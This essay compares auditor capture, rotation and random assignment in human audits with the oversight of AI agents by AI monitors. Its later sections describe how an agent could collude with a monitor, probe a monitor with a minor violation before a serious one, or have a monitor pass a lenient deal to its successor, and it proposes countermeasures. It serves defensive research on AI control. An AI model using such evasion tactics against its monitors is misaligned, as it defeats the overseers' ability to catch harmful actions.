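A field experiment supports the idea that noise can protect informants. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by telephone. According to the economics site VoxDev, they asked 2,245 workers about harassment by their direct supervisors and randomly assigned the survey method. For some workers, the system recorded a random share of answers as complaints whatever the worker said, so a supervisor who saw a complaint couldn't be sure that the worker had made it.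 The firm can still estimate the true complaint rate. For example, if it records a random 20 per cent of answers as complaints and the total comes to 24 per cent, about 5 per cent of workers actually complained.

The noise increased reports of physical harassment by 290 per cent, from 1.5 per cent of workers under direct questioning. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271 per cent from 1.8 per cent, and reports of threats by 45 per cent from 9.9 per cent. González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues note in a later abstract that removing information identifying a worker's team did not increase reporting. The increases under noise are good evidence that people who fear retaliation report more when they can deny having done so. The study didn't test random investigations, or whether noise would make a bribed auditor honest.

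### How the secret gets out

A factory that deals with the same inspector every year can learn whether he is paid. Suppose again that half the inspectors earn 100 and half earn nothing. In the first year, a factory that dumps and offers a token bribe breaks even on average. If the inspector accepts, the factory knows that he is unpaid and can gain almost 50 the next year. If he refuses, it can stop dumping. Over the two years it expects to gain almost 25, so dumping is profitable. In their model of repeated hiring, Ortner and Chassang avoid this problem by assuming that the agency randomly reassigns inspectors in every period. That works only if factories don't tell each other what they have learned. Repetition can also undermine the prisoner's dilemma between two auditors, as Kofman and Lawarrée acknowledge, because auditors who meet again can reward each other's silence.

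The factory might also approach the inspector before it dumps anything. If he refuses, it stays within the law and loses nothing, so under the half-and-half scheme it can dump half the time. In Ortner and Chassang's 2016 version, preventing all dumping then requires paying every inspector the full 100 again. It may be cheaper to allow some dumping. If each case costs the agency 100, their formula gives a scheme that permits dumping 37 per cent of the time and costs about 63 in wages and damage. The agency could make early approaches riskier by punishing the offer of a bribe, as the New York police did.

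Inspectors could also tell factories their own pay. Ortner and Chassang reply that factories would have no reason to believe them, because an inspector with little to lose would claim to have a lot in order to get a larger bribe. This argument assumes that the inspector can't show factories his contract and that he wants to bargain. Close friends might tell each other the truth because neither wants to take advantage of the other. Two copies of an AI model with the same goal might too, if they could communicate.

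### Pairing monitors with agents in secret

An AI company could apply these ideas by keeping several monitors and drawing one at random for each session, without telling the agent which. The agent would then not know whether its monitor would flag a bad action. With the factory's numbers, a bad action gains 50 and a flag brings a penalty of 100, so at least half the monitors would have to flag the action to deter the agent. If only two in ten would, the expected penalty is 20, which is less than the gain of 50, and the agent goes ahead. This calculation assumes that the agent tries to avoid flags.

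The monitors have to differ from each other. If all ten are copies of one model with the same instructions, the agent can predict the response without knowing which monitor was drawn. Secret pairing also can't help if every monitor has the same blind spot or is inclined to let every agent escape.

The company can also hide the agent's identity from the monitor to prevent traded favours, although the agent's style might reveal it. A new draw for each session, with no memory carried over, would make it harder for either side to learn about the other. But if the agent can see immediately whether the monitor raised a flag, it can test the monitor with a minor violation and save a serious one for later in the same session. Delaying the response until the session ends would prevent this, but might allow a harmful action to finish. If the company interrupts sessions, it could also interrupt some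 that no monitor flagged, so that an interruption wouldn't prove that the monitor had raised a flag.

None of the studies above tested secret pairing. Ortner and Chassang, Kofman and Lawarrée, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel derived their results mathematically, and Boudreau and colleagues tested a way of recording complaints. Even the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat, India, didn't keep the pairing secret once an auditor arrived at the plant. A company could test secret pairing directly by telling agents in some sessions, but not in others, which monitor they had drawn, and comparing how many planted violations the monitors flagged. The test would be informative only if some of the agents and monitors were inclined to collude, since honest ones would produce the same result in both kinds of session.

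## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Random assignment in Gujarat took away the plant's power to choose its auditor, although the pairing wasn't secret. In most audit markets, the audited party picks the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next time. An auditor who depends on that party for future work has a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe.

Suppose a client brings an auditor a profit of 10 a year and would normally stay for another five years. If a critical report drives the client away, the auditor loses 50. A false report could lose the auditor its licence, which is worth 400, but the regulator exposes only one false report in 20, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 400 = 20 and the auditor does better by lying. If clients kept hiring their own auditors, the regulator would have to expose more than one false report in eight to make honesty the better choice. If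 the regulator assigned the auditors instead, a critical report would not lose the auditor any business, and even a small risk of exposure would favour honesty. The client could still offer a bribe, but the auditor could report the offer.

In every audit market known to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues when they wrote *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the audited party hired the auditor directly. They cite evidence of the resulting bias from credit rating agencies, most of which are paid by the companies they rate. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

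### Environmental audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced the country's first environmental audits by outside firms. A plant with high pollution potential had to hire a private audit firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The firm then sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

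The scheme had several safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Plants that still hired their own auditors during the experiment reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. Their clients had no reason to complain, because they needed a report that showed compliance and it was cheaper without the laboratory work.

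The board trusted the reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality. Industry sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the board didn't follow up on them.

### The experiment

The researchers worked with the board to change the rules for some plants in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants they found subject to the audit requirement in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw placed 233 plants in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old rules as a control group.

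Each plant in the treatment group had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges backchecked a random 20 per cent of readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck, but the colleges did not announce their visits.

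In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The researchers compared each auditor's readings with the backchecks and paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also visited control plants. The auditors there did not know such visits were possible, and the results did not affect their pay or reach the board. For each of these plants, the researchers could compare a reading from an auditor the plant had hired with one from a team with no stake in the result.

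The legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of the control plants met this limit, and that 73 per cent had readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. But the backchecks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range, and 59 per cent above the limit.

The backchecks didn't bunch under the limit as the auditors' readings did, which suggests that some of those readings were false. Bunching alone wouldn't prove that anyone lied, because plants might clean up only as far as the law demands, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. In either case, though, the backchecks would have bunched too.

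The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, and no plant would have paid to hide low pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure just inside the limit than to measure and document a very low reading. Some of the false figures therefore look more like skipped work than favours, although an auditor who had agreed a report's contents with the plant in advance would also have skipped the measurements.

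Across all eight pollutants in the main comparison, 56 per cent of backcheck readings at control plants were within the limit, while the auditors put the share at nearly 85 per cent. The researchers use this gap of 29 percentage points to measure false compliance.

Some of that gap may have arisen even where auditors were honest, because plants knew the dates of audit visits in advance but not those of backchecks. A plant could have run its filters properly on the day of the audit and switched them off afterwards, so that the auditor correctly recorded less pollution than the backcheck did. Advance notice can't easily explain why so many readings fell just under the limit, or why the gap shrank in the treatment group, where plants also knew the dates. The control plants that received backchecks were not a random sample, because the researchers gave priority to those whose auditors also worked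 in the treatment group. The figure for the whole control group could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than 29 per cent.

The treatment reduced false compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. But auditors in the treatment group still placed 39 per cent of particle readings in the narrow band under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report in each year. When the researchers adjusted for differences between plants that filed and plants that didn't, the reduction was 19 points.

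### The same auditors under both sets of rules

Nine of the 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of 34 in the second, worked in both the treatment and control groups at the same time. The researchers could therefore compare what a firm reported about plants that had hired it with what it reported about plants assigned to it by lot. This comparison matters because the result would mean much less if honest firms had volunteered for the treatment and left the control plants to the others.

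At assigned plants, the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit than they were at control plants. The difference across all firms was 15 points, so a better choice of firms can't account for the drop. Extra income might have made firms more careful in general, or they might have behaved better because they knew researchers were studying them, but either effect should have improved their work for control plants too. The comparison therefore weakens both explanations.

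This test relies on the auditors' reports alone. Duflo and colleagues also ran a stricter test, comparing each report with its backcheck, but the results were less conclusive. Across all firms, under-reporting in the treatment group fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread). Within the same firms, the estimate was 0.15 and was not statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual level of confidence. Only about 1,100 readings had a matching backcheck, compared with more than 13,000 readings in the first test, so the weaker result is not surprising.

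Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in 1997 that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Audit firms in Gujarat did become more truthful when the client could no longer choose or dismiss them. But the researchers assigned firms to plants at random, so few can have had a long relationship with their plants. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same incentives would keep auditors truthful after years of friendship with a client.

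### Four changes in one package

The treatment combined random assignment, flat pay from a central pool, backchecks and accuracy pay. Every treatment plant received all four changes, so the experiment measures their combined effect but can't separate the effect of each. Testing every combination would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few in each group for reliable estimates.

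They also expected some parts to fail if introduced alone. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep a higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with backchecks. With random assignment alone, the old fee would not have covered the cost of the measurements.

The extra money probably did little by itself. The flat fee was 21,000 rupees above the average price in the control group, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that honest work added about 26,000 rupees in travel and laboratory costs. On these averages, an auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them ended up about 5,000 rupees worse off. The fee made honest work affordable but not more profitable than fraud, so auditors must have had some other reason to do it. Di Tella and Schargrodsky's (2003) study of hospital purchasing in Buenos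 Aires supports this interpretation, since higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

Some evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped. Reported pollution in the treatment group fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group at the start of the second, when the new pay scheme began. However, auditors had also learned how their first-year readings scored and received new assignments for the second year, and either could have contributed to the jump.

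The accuracy bonus was also small. The best-paid auditors received 17,500 rupees (about $350) more per audit than the worst-paid. A plant that feared losing its electricity could probably have offered an auditor more. Auditors may have worried more about losing later assignments or their certification, although the researchers announced no such penalty.

### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. Most of the reduction was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A few control plants with extremely high readings raise the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

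The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. These were also the plants the board was most likely to punish severely. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases. When it was less than 1.5 times the limit, the board did so in fewer than 10 per cent, so an honest report carried little risk for a plant slightly over the limit.

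Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300 per plant, but the cost figure includes only part of what plants spend to reduce pollution. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that the effect could fade if backcheckers began to collude with the auditors. A partial safeguard was that the engineering colleges doing the backchecks could not audit these plants, so they had no clients among them to lose. In a permanent system, someone would still have to decide who chooses and pays the colleges.

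### Who picks the auditors of AI developers

Illinois is the first US state to require yearly outside audits of AI developers, the Daily Herald reported. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) records. California and New York already had laws on the most advanced AI models, but those laws only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

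Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. From January 2028, the audit rule covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenues. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the results.

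A plant in Gujarat could withhold the fee until it got the report it wanted. The Illinois rule forbids this, but a developer can still pay a critical auditor in full and hire a different one the following year. An auditor could also earn most of its income from one developer without owning any of the developer's shares. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether this counts as one.

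The Act gives the auditor a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking, for reasons of security or confidentiality. The auditor gives the finished report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why. In Gujarat, the auditor submitted its report to both the regulator and the plant, so the plant could not edit the report before the regulator read it.

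The auditors also check against different standards. A pollution auditor compares a reading with a limit set by the government, whereas the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules, which include following a safety framework that the developer wrote itself. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework.

The Act penalizes developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but it sets no penalty for an auditor who files a false report. It also doesn't require anyone to repeat part of the audit.

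CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, objected in May that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor. Later amendments clarified the qualifications, and the final text requires demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of powerful AI models. This should exclude unqualified auditors, but a competent auditor can still depend on the client.

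California's AB 1405 provides a way to sanction auditors. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency has to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody may sell an audit covered by the law without registering. The agency can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

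An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to its summary, the final law instead bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit and, more generally, from having interests or relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer may therefore be able to wait until the audit is over and then apply, which would leave room for the kind of hidden reward that Tirole described.

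A second California law, SB 813, creates a category of approved assessors called independent verification organisations. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it the first framework of its kind in the country. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state agency to develop criteria for approving these organisations by January 2028, but no developer has to use one. An approved organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", if the payment doesn't depend on the results. It must also report funding changes that bear on its independence.

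Market rates may be too low to pay for a proper audit. In Gujarat, they were well below the cost of doing the work because clients were paying for a favourable document. SB 813 could create a similar demand, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system may treat an audit under the law's standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A developer will want such an audit on file and may look for a cheap one.

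| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Can pay depend on the findings? | Routine second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Yes, in practice | None |
| Gujarat, treatment group | Researchers, by lot | A central pool | Only on their accuracy, in the second year | Backchecks on 20 per cent of readings |
| Illinois Act | The developer | The developer | No | None required |
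| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer may pay | No | None required |

Voluntary arrangements leave developers even more control. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. No regulator can use it to impose an auditor on a company that refuses one.

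OpenAI's embedded assessments also rest on agreements between the company and its evaluators. The current agreement protects Apollo's reports by limiting redaction, but OpenAI could still choose a more lenient evaluator once it ended. OpenAI also approves which employees the assessors may speak to freely, which gives it some influence over what they learn. An evaluator of AI models depends on the developer for almost everything it examines, whereas a pollution auditor needs only a sample from the chimney.

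### The case for letting developers pay

Access is a strong argument for letting developers choose and fund their evaluators. A company may show unreleased models, source code and internal logs to people it trusts, and give outsiders only what the law demands. An independent auditor with very little access may therefore find less than a dependent one with full access. Tirole saw limited access as a drawback of consulting firms too.

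Few organisations can test whether an advanced model would deceive its developers, so a lottery might assign this work to a team that specialises in data protection. The auditor also needs time to understand the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in financial auditing, where learning a client's books is expensive, and suggest that assignments longer than a year may work better there.

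Judging safety is also less straightforward than measuring smoke. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the Illinois bill would require private auditors to make highly subjective judgements, CNHI reported. If an audit is partly subjective, a developer has some reason to want a say in who conducts it. But subjective judgements are also easier to skew in a client's favour, and a second auditor would find it harder to prove that the first had done so.

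Developers can also act faster than legislatures. Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028, and California's register may not open until 2029. An evaluator that a company invites in can start as soon as they agree on terms. Companies don't always oppose compulsory audits. OpenAI and Anthropic, both likely to fall under the Illinois law, supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald.

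The main argument against letting companies choose and pay their own auditors is that auditors need repeat business. This need could be greater in AI than it was in Gujarat, where an environmental audit team could have up to 15 clients a year and could bear to lose one. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so an auditor with two of them as clients could lose half its income by offending one. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation may protect quality better in concentrated markets, since a scandal would hurt a well-known auditor more. They add that recent US history gives little reason to rely on this without a regulator.

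Most of the advantages of developer funding don't require the developer to choose the auditor. A law can grant access to an assigned auditor as easily as to a hired one, though a resentful developer may still do only the minimum. A regulator worried about expertise could approve a list of qualified teams and choose only from that list. Assignments could last several years, with a fixed end date, and the developer could not dismiss the team early. The speed of inviting evaluators directly is harder to replace, so invited evaluators are useful until an assignment system exists.

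Developers could also keep paying for audits under such a system. The Illinois General Assembly already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the Act. If the state collected audit fees the same way and paid the auditors itself, an auditor would have no reason to please a developer in the hope of another contract. This would resemble Gujarat's central pool, but it would need new legislation because the current fee covers only administration.

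Backchecks could be easier for some AI audits than for pollution. Smoke from a chimney changes from day to day, so even two honest auditors will get different readings. A saved version of a model stays the same, so a second team could repeat the first team's tests on it and compare the results. If the regulator picked a random fifth of the tests to repeat, the first team would have to expect that any of them might be checked. The second team would need the same access as the first, and it could not repeat interviews or judgements about the company's culture as exactly.

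Inside an AI company, the same conflict can arise over monitors. Suppose a product team chooses the monitor that reads its agent's sessions and pays for the computing time. It has ten honest monitors to choose from, which catch between 50 and 95 per cent of harmful actions. If the team tries them all and keeps the one that interrupts its work least, it may well end up with the one that catches 50 per cent. The team's choice has then produced a lenient overseer, even though the monitor is honest and has no contract to protect. A company can avoid this by having a separate group select the monitor, test it on planted cases and pay for it from a common budget.

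## Rotating auditors

Where the audited party chooses its auditor, the law can still limit how long each auditor stays. Rotation means replacing an overseer after a set period, even if nobody suspects it of anything. In company audits, the rule may apply to the partner (the senior accountant who leads the audit), so that a colleague from the same firm takes over, or to the whole firm, so that a competitor takes over. Public bodies rotate individual officials. Customs services, for example, move staff between offices at regular intervals, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

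### Favours, successors and lost knowledge

Rotation makes side deals less attractive because it shortens the time a client has to return a favour. Suppose an auditor puts the risk of overlooking a false figure at 30, and the client can return favours worth 10 for each year they continue working together. If they have five years left, the favours total 50 and outweigh the risk, but if they have only two, the favours total 20 and he does better by reporting.

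An auditor who has approved a false figure also risks exposure by his successor. She didn't approve the earlier accounts, so she has less reason to defend them. If he expects her to read his files, he has a reason to correct the figure before he leaves. She is less likely to expose him if the two know each other well or belong to the same firm, which a scandal would also hurt. CUHK Business School notes that close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors in China raise doubts about how well rotation works there.

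When auditors rotate, some of their knowledge of the client is lost. An auditor in her fifth year may know that a client's sales always dip in March and would investigate if they didn't, while a newcomer might see nothing odd. Pettinicchio (2020) points out in *Empirical evidence* that frequent rotation also gives auditors less reason to learn about a client.

### Changing the partner

US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years and stay away for another five. The same limit applies to the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) studied the effects with confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US audit firms. The data covered 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014 and included 3,852 changes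 of lead partner. The five-year limit forced 62 per cent of these changes.

Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so Gipper and colleagues used several indirect measures. One was the size of a company's accruals, the income and costs it has recorded before any cash changes hands. Accruals rest partly on estimates, which managers can adjust to make the accounts look better. The researchers also checked whether companies later had to correct their accounts, how often auditors warned of weak internal controls, and whether inspectors found faults in the audits.

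Almost none of these measures changed over a partner's five years. The accruals test could have detected a change of 0.07 per cent of a client's assets per year, or $700,000 for a company with $1 billion in assets, so it would probably have detected a large effect on accruals.

The exception was that companies announced corrections to their accounts more often in the two years after a new partner arrived, as one would expect if new partners find their predecessors' mistakes. But accounts that later needed correcting were no more common towards the end of a partner's term, so there was no sign that mistakes built up as partners and clients grew closer.

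These results don't rule out harm from long relationships. If partners became lenient only after eight years, a five-year limit would prevent that leniency, and quality over the five years would look just as flat. Gipper and colleagues suggest that the limit may be short enough to prevent a major decline. They also found that serious faults in the audit firms' own internal inspections became slightly more common as partners stayed longer, though this could easily be due to chance.

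Rotation had a clear cost. Audit hours were higher in the first two years under a new partner, while fees dropped in the first year and then recovered. At larger clients, the incoming partner seems to have worked alongside the outgoing one before the handover, a practice called shadowing. This preserves knowledge of the client, but the incoming partner gets it from the person whose judgements she is supposed to question.

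Some partners left before their five years were up. When the records showed no ordinary reason, such as retirement or promotion, the client's accounts in the year before had needed correcting more often, and inspectors had found faults more often. Audit firms may have removed these partners because of poor work. A study that combined their departures with scheduled ones could attribute the effects of dismissals to rotation.

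*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, by Lennox, Wu and Zhang, found a more favourable result in China. The study used records of audit adjustments, the corrections an auditor requires before a company publishes its accounts. Mandatory rotation appeared to improve audits in the years immediately before and after a change of partner. The improvement beforehand fits the idea that outgoing partners take more care because a colleague will soon see their work.

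Adjustments reflect an auditor's work more directly than accruals do, because accruals also depend on the client's business and its managers. That may be one reason the two studies disagree. Another may be that outside monitoring is stronger in the United States, where auditors face strict inspection and a high risk of lawsuits, so rotation has less to correct.

China also lets partners return after only two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that clients who had faced larger adjustments just before the two years ended were more likely to get their old partner back. A client who finds the replacement too strict may be able to wait for the old partner to return, and a departing partner who expects to return still has a reason to keep the client happy.

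### Changing the firm

Changing the whole audit firm breaks more ties, but it also loses more knowledge. Italy has required this for decades. A company there appoints an audit firm for three years and can renew the appointment twice, for a maximum of nine years. Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in a new firm's first three years than later. New firms charged less at first, but their later fees more than made up for the discount. The researchers concluded that the Italian evidence doesn't support mandatory rotation.

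Inexperience is one explanation for the weak early years. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) proposed another in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*: an auditor in its first or second term wants the client to reappoint it. If the client is worth 10 a year, an auditor has up to 60 in future income at stake near the end of its first term and 30 at the end of its second. In the third term it can no longer be reappointed. They measured quality by how cautious the accounts were, and a Bocconi University summary reports that quality was highest in the last term.

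This result is hard to reconcile with the view that familiarity makes auditors lenient, since the auditor and client know each other best in the last term. It doesn't show whether the difference came from knowing the client better or from no longer needing reappointment, because both are true at the end. A single nine-year term would help separate these explanations. The auditor would still have to learn about the client but would never need reappointment, so if early audits were still poor, inexperience would be the likelier cause.

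The 431 voluntary changes of audit firm in Gipper and colleagues' US data show both sides of the trade-off. In the first year, the new firm was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's controls, which could mean it saw problems the old firm had missed or tolerated. But inspectors were also more likely to find faults in the new firm's own work. These clients may have changed firms because they were already in difficulty, so the figures are a poor guide to the effects of compulsory rotation.

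Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of mandatory rotation of audit firms when Congress was reforming audits in 2002, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress didn't adopt it. The European Union has required rotation since 2016 for listed companies and some others, usually after ten years. Member states may allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids for the audit.

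The long limits and transition periods make the reform slow to evaluate. *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation*, by Basioudis, Cuellar-Fernández and Garcia Lacalle, covers Spanish listed companies from 2011 to 2018, but it examines what audit firms charged for audits and other services, not whether the audits became more honest or accurate.

### Changing the official

*Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) isolated the effect of rotation on favours in a laboratory experiment. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, played 30 rounds of a game for money, half of them as firms and half as public officials. In each round, a firm could send an official up to 9 talers, the game's currency, for a fee of 2. The official received three times the amount sent, then chose between an honest decision, which gave each player 36, and a favour, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but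 took 3 from each of 16 other participants. Each accepted bribe also carried a 0.3 per cent risk that both players would lose everything they had earned in the game.

If a firm gives an official a bribe of 6 and she does the favour, both end the round with 48, which is 12 more than each would get without the bribe. If she keeps the money but decides honestly, she gets 54 and the firm gets only 28. A firm that will meet her again can punish this by never bribing her again, so she gains 6 once and loses 12 in every later round. The firm can't make this threat if it may never knowingly meet her again.

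Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs of firms and officials with 27 pairs that the computer reshuffled every round. In the fixed pairs, firms offered an average of 2.93 talers per round, and officials chose the harmful favour 43.3 per cent of the time. In the reshuffled pairs, the average offer was 1.65 talers, and officials chose the harmful favour 14.3 per cent of the time. Officials in the reshuffled pairs were also less likely to return the favour when they received an offer.

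The fixed pairs made deals even though everyone knew that the game would end after 30 rounds. In theory, the known end date should have prevented bribery even in these pairs, because an official has no reason to do a favour in the last round, so the firm has no reason to bribe her then, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round in turn. The deals show that a known end date does not always prevent collusion, so an auditor with a five-year limit may still exchange favours in the early years.

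*Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) reports bribery experiments in both countries. Participants who played officials were more likely to take a bribe and give nothing in return when they faced strangers. German participants who played firms seem to have expected this, since they offered bribes less often and in smaller amounts.

These experiments are good evidence that people find it harder to make side deals with strangers. They can't show whether rotation is worthwhile overall, because new officials in Abbink's game were just as competent as the ones they replaced. Abbink acknowledges that his design leaves out the cost of training and the problems caused by unfamiliarity. He explains that there is so little evidence from real offices because corruption is hard to measure before and after a reform, and because governments tend to act after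 scandals, when officials are being more careful anyway.

### How a benefit can disappear in the figures

Abbink counted bribes and the decisions they bought, while most audit studies examine the finished accounts, where leniency and honest error have the same effect. Suppose a company's accounts contain ten false figures. A long-serving auditor finds nine but hides three to help the client, so he reports six. His successor knows the company less well and finds only six, but she reports them all. Rotation has ended the collusion, but four false figures still go unreported, so a study of accruals would show no effect.

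The balance between lost knowledge and weaker ties to the client depends on whether the partner or the whole firm changes. A new partner inherits the firm's files and can ask her predecessor for help, so the audit loses little knowledge, but she shares the firm's interest in keeping the client. A new firm doesn't share the old firm's history with the client and has to rebuild much of the knowledge. This may explain why changes of partner had so little effect on quality in the US data, while new firms in Italy started badly.

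### When the client picks the successor

In Gujarat, false reporting was widespread even though the old rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant. A plant whose auditor had to leave could hire another lenient one. Two lenient firms could exchange clients every three years and lose no business.

Because plants chose their own auditors, a successor was also less likely to expose false readings. An audit firm that revealed its predecessor's false readings would have discouraged other plants from hiring it. A reputation for leniency won a firm work across the market, and the firm kept that reputation when it changed clients. The experiment there didn't vary the three-year limit, so its results don't show how much more false reporting, if any, there would have been without it.

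### What rotation could mean for AI monitors

The simplest way to rotate an AI monitor is to clear its context (the text it works from) and any notes it has kept from earlier sessions. If the monitor and an agent had been trading leniency, the monitor would then have no record of past favours to return. But many monitors may already start each session without memory of earlier ones, in which case clearing the context would change nothing.

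A reset also leaves the model's blind spots and inclinations unchanged. It only erases the overseer's memory of the client, whereas rotating human auditors brings in someone with different habits and loyalties.

Replacing the monitor with a newer version from the same developer could change those inclinations, because the developer has trained the model further or trained a new one from scratch. The change may not be an improvement. The new version might notice more but report less, and tests on the old version wouldn't show whether it does. The two versions may also have learned from much of the same data and so have the same blind spots. If the company upgrades the agent to the same new version, the monitor and the agent will be as closely related as before.

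Replacing the monitor with another developer's model is the nearest equivalent to changing the audit firm. This removes any leniency that comes from the monitor and the agent being the same model, and the new monitor may detect different problems. It doesn't guarantee independence, because models from different developers can also share errors. The company would have to adjust its instructions and alarm settings for the new model, and might have to show confidential logs to a competitor.

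The knowledge lost in rotation may be a smaller problem for AI monitors than for human auditors. A company can give a new monitor a short list of facts about the agent's normal work, such as when backups should run, and leave out the history of past sessions. A person should write the list, because a colluding monitor could use its notes to pass the deal on to its successor.

The new monitor can also read the old monitor's sessions, so collusion is more likely to be exposed than in human audits, where a new partner rarely repeats all of last year's work. In the backup case, the new monitor might find the deletion weeks after the old one let it pass. Before the change, the company could run both monitors side by side for a while and hide the old one's verdicts from the new one. This would keep an experienced monitor in place and avoid the drawback of shadowing, where the newcomer picks up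 the predecessor's judgements.

All the studies described here were of people, so they do not measure how quickly an AI monitor becomes lenient towards an agent or how much accuracy it loses after a reset. A company would have to measure both on its own systems before deciding how often to rotate monitors. If a monitor with a memory misses no more planted violations in its hundredth session with an agent than in its first, it has not become more lenient, and clearing its memory may only remove useful knowledge.

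## Shared errors and leniency when a model reviews its own kind

Clearing a monitor's memory does not remove the blind spots it shares with the agent, and developers often use the same model for both roles. Coding agents review their own changes before anyone accepts them, and some assistants decide whether their own next action is safe. Such a monitor may also judge an action more leniently when the action appears to be its own, even without any intent to collude.

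### How often two monitors miss the same case

If two monitors each miss a share *p* of harmful actions, and their misses are independent, they both miss a share *p*² of those actions. With *p* = 0.1, that is 1 per cent.

Monitors with similar training are unlikely to be independent. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one monitor makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same actions. The chance that both miss is then

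p² + r × p(1 − p)

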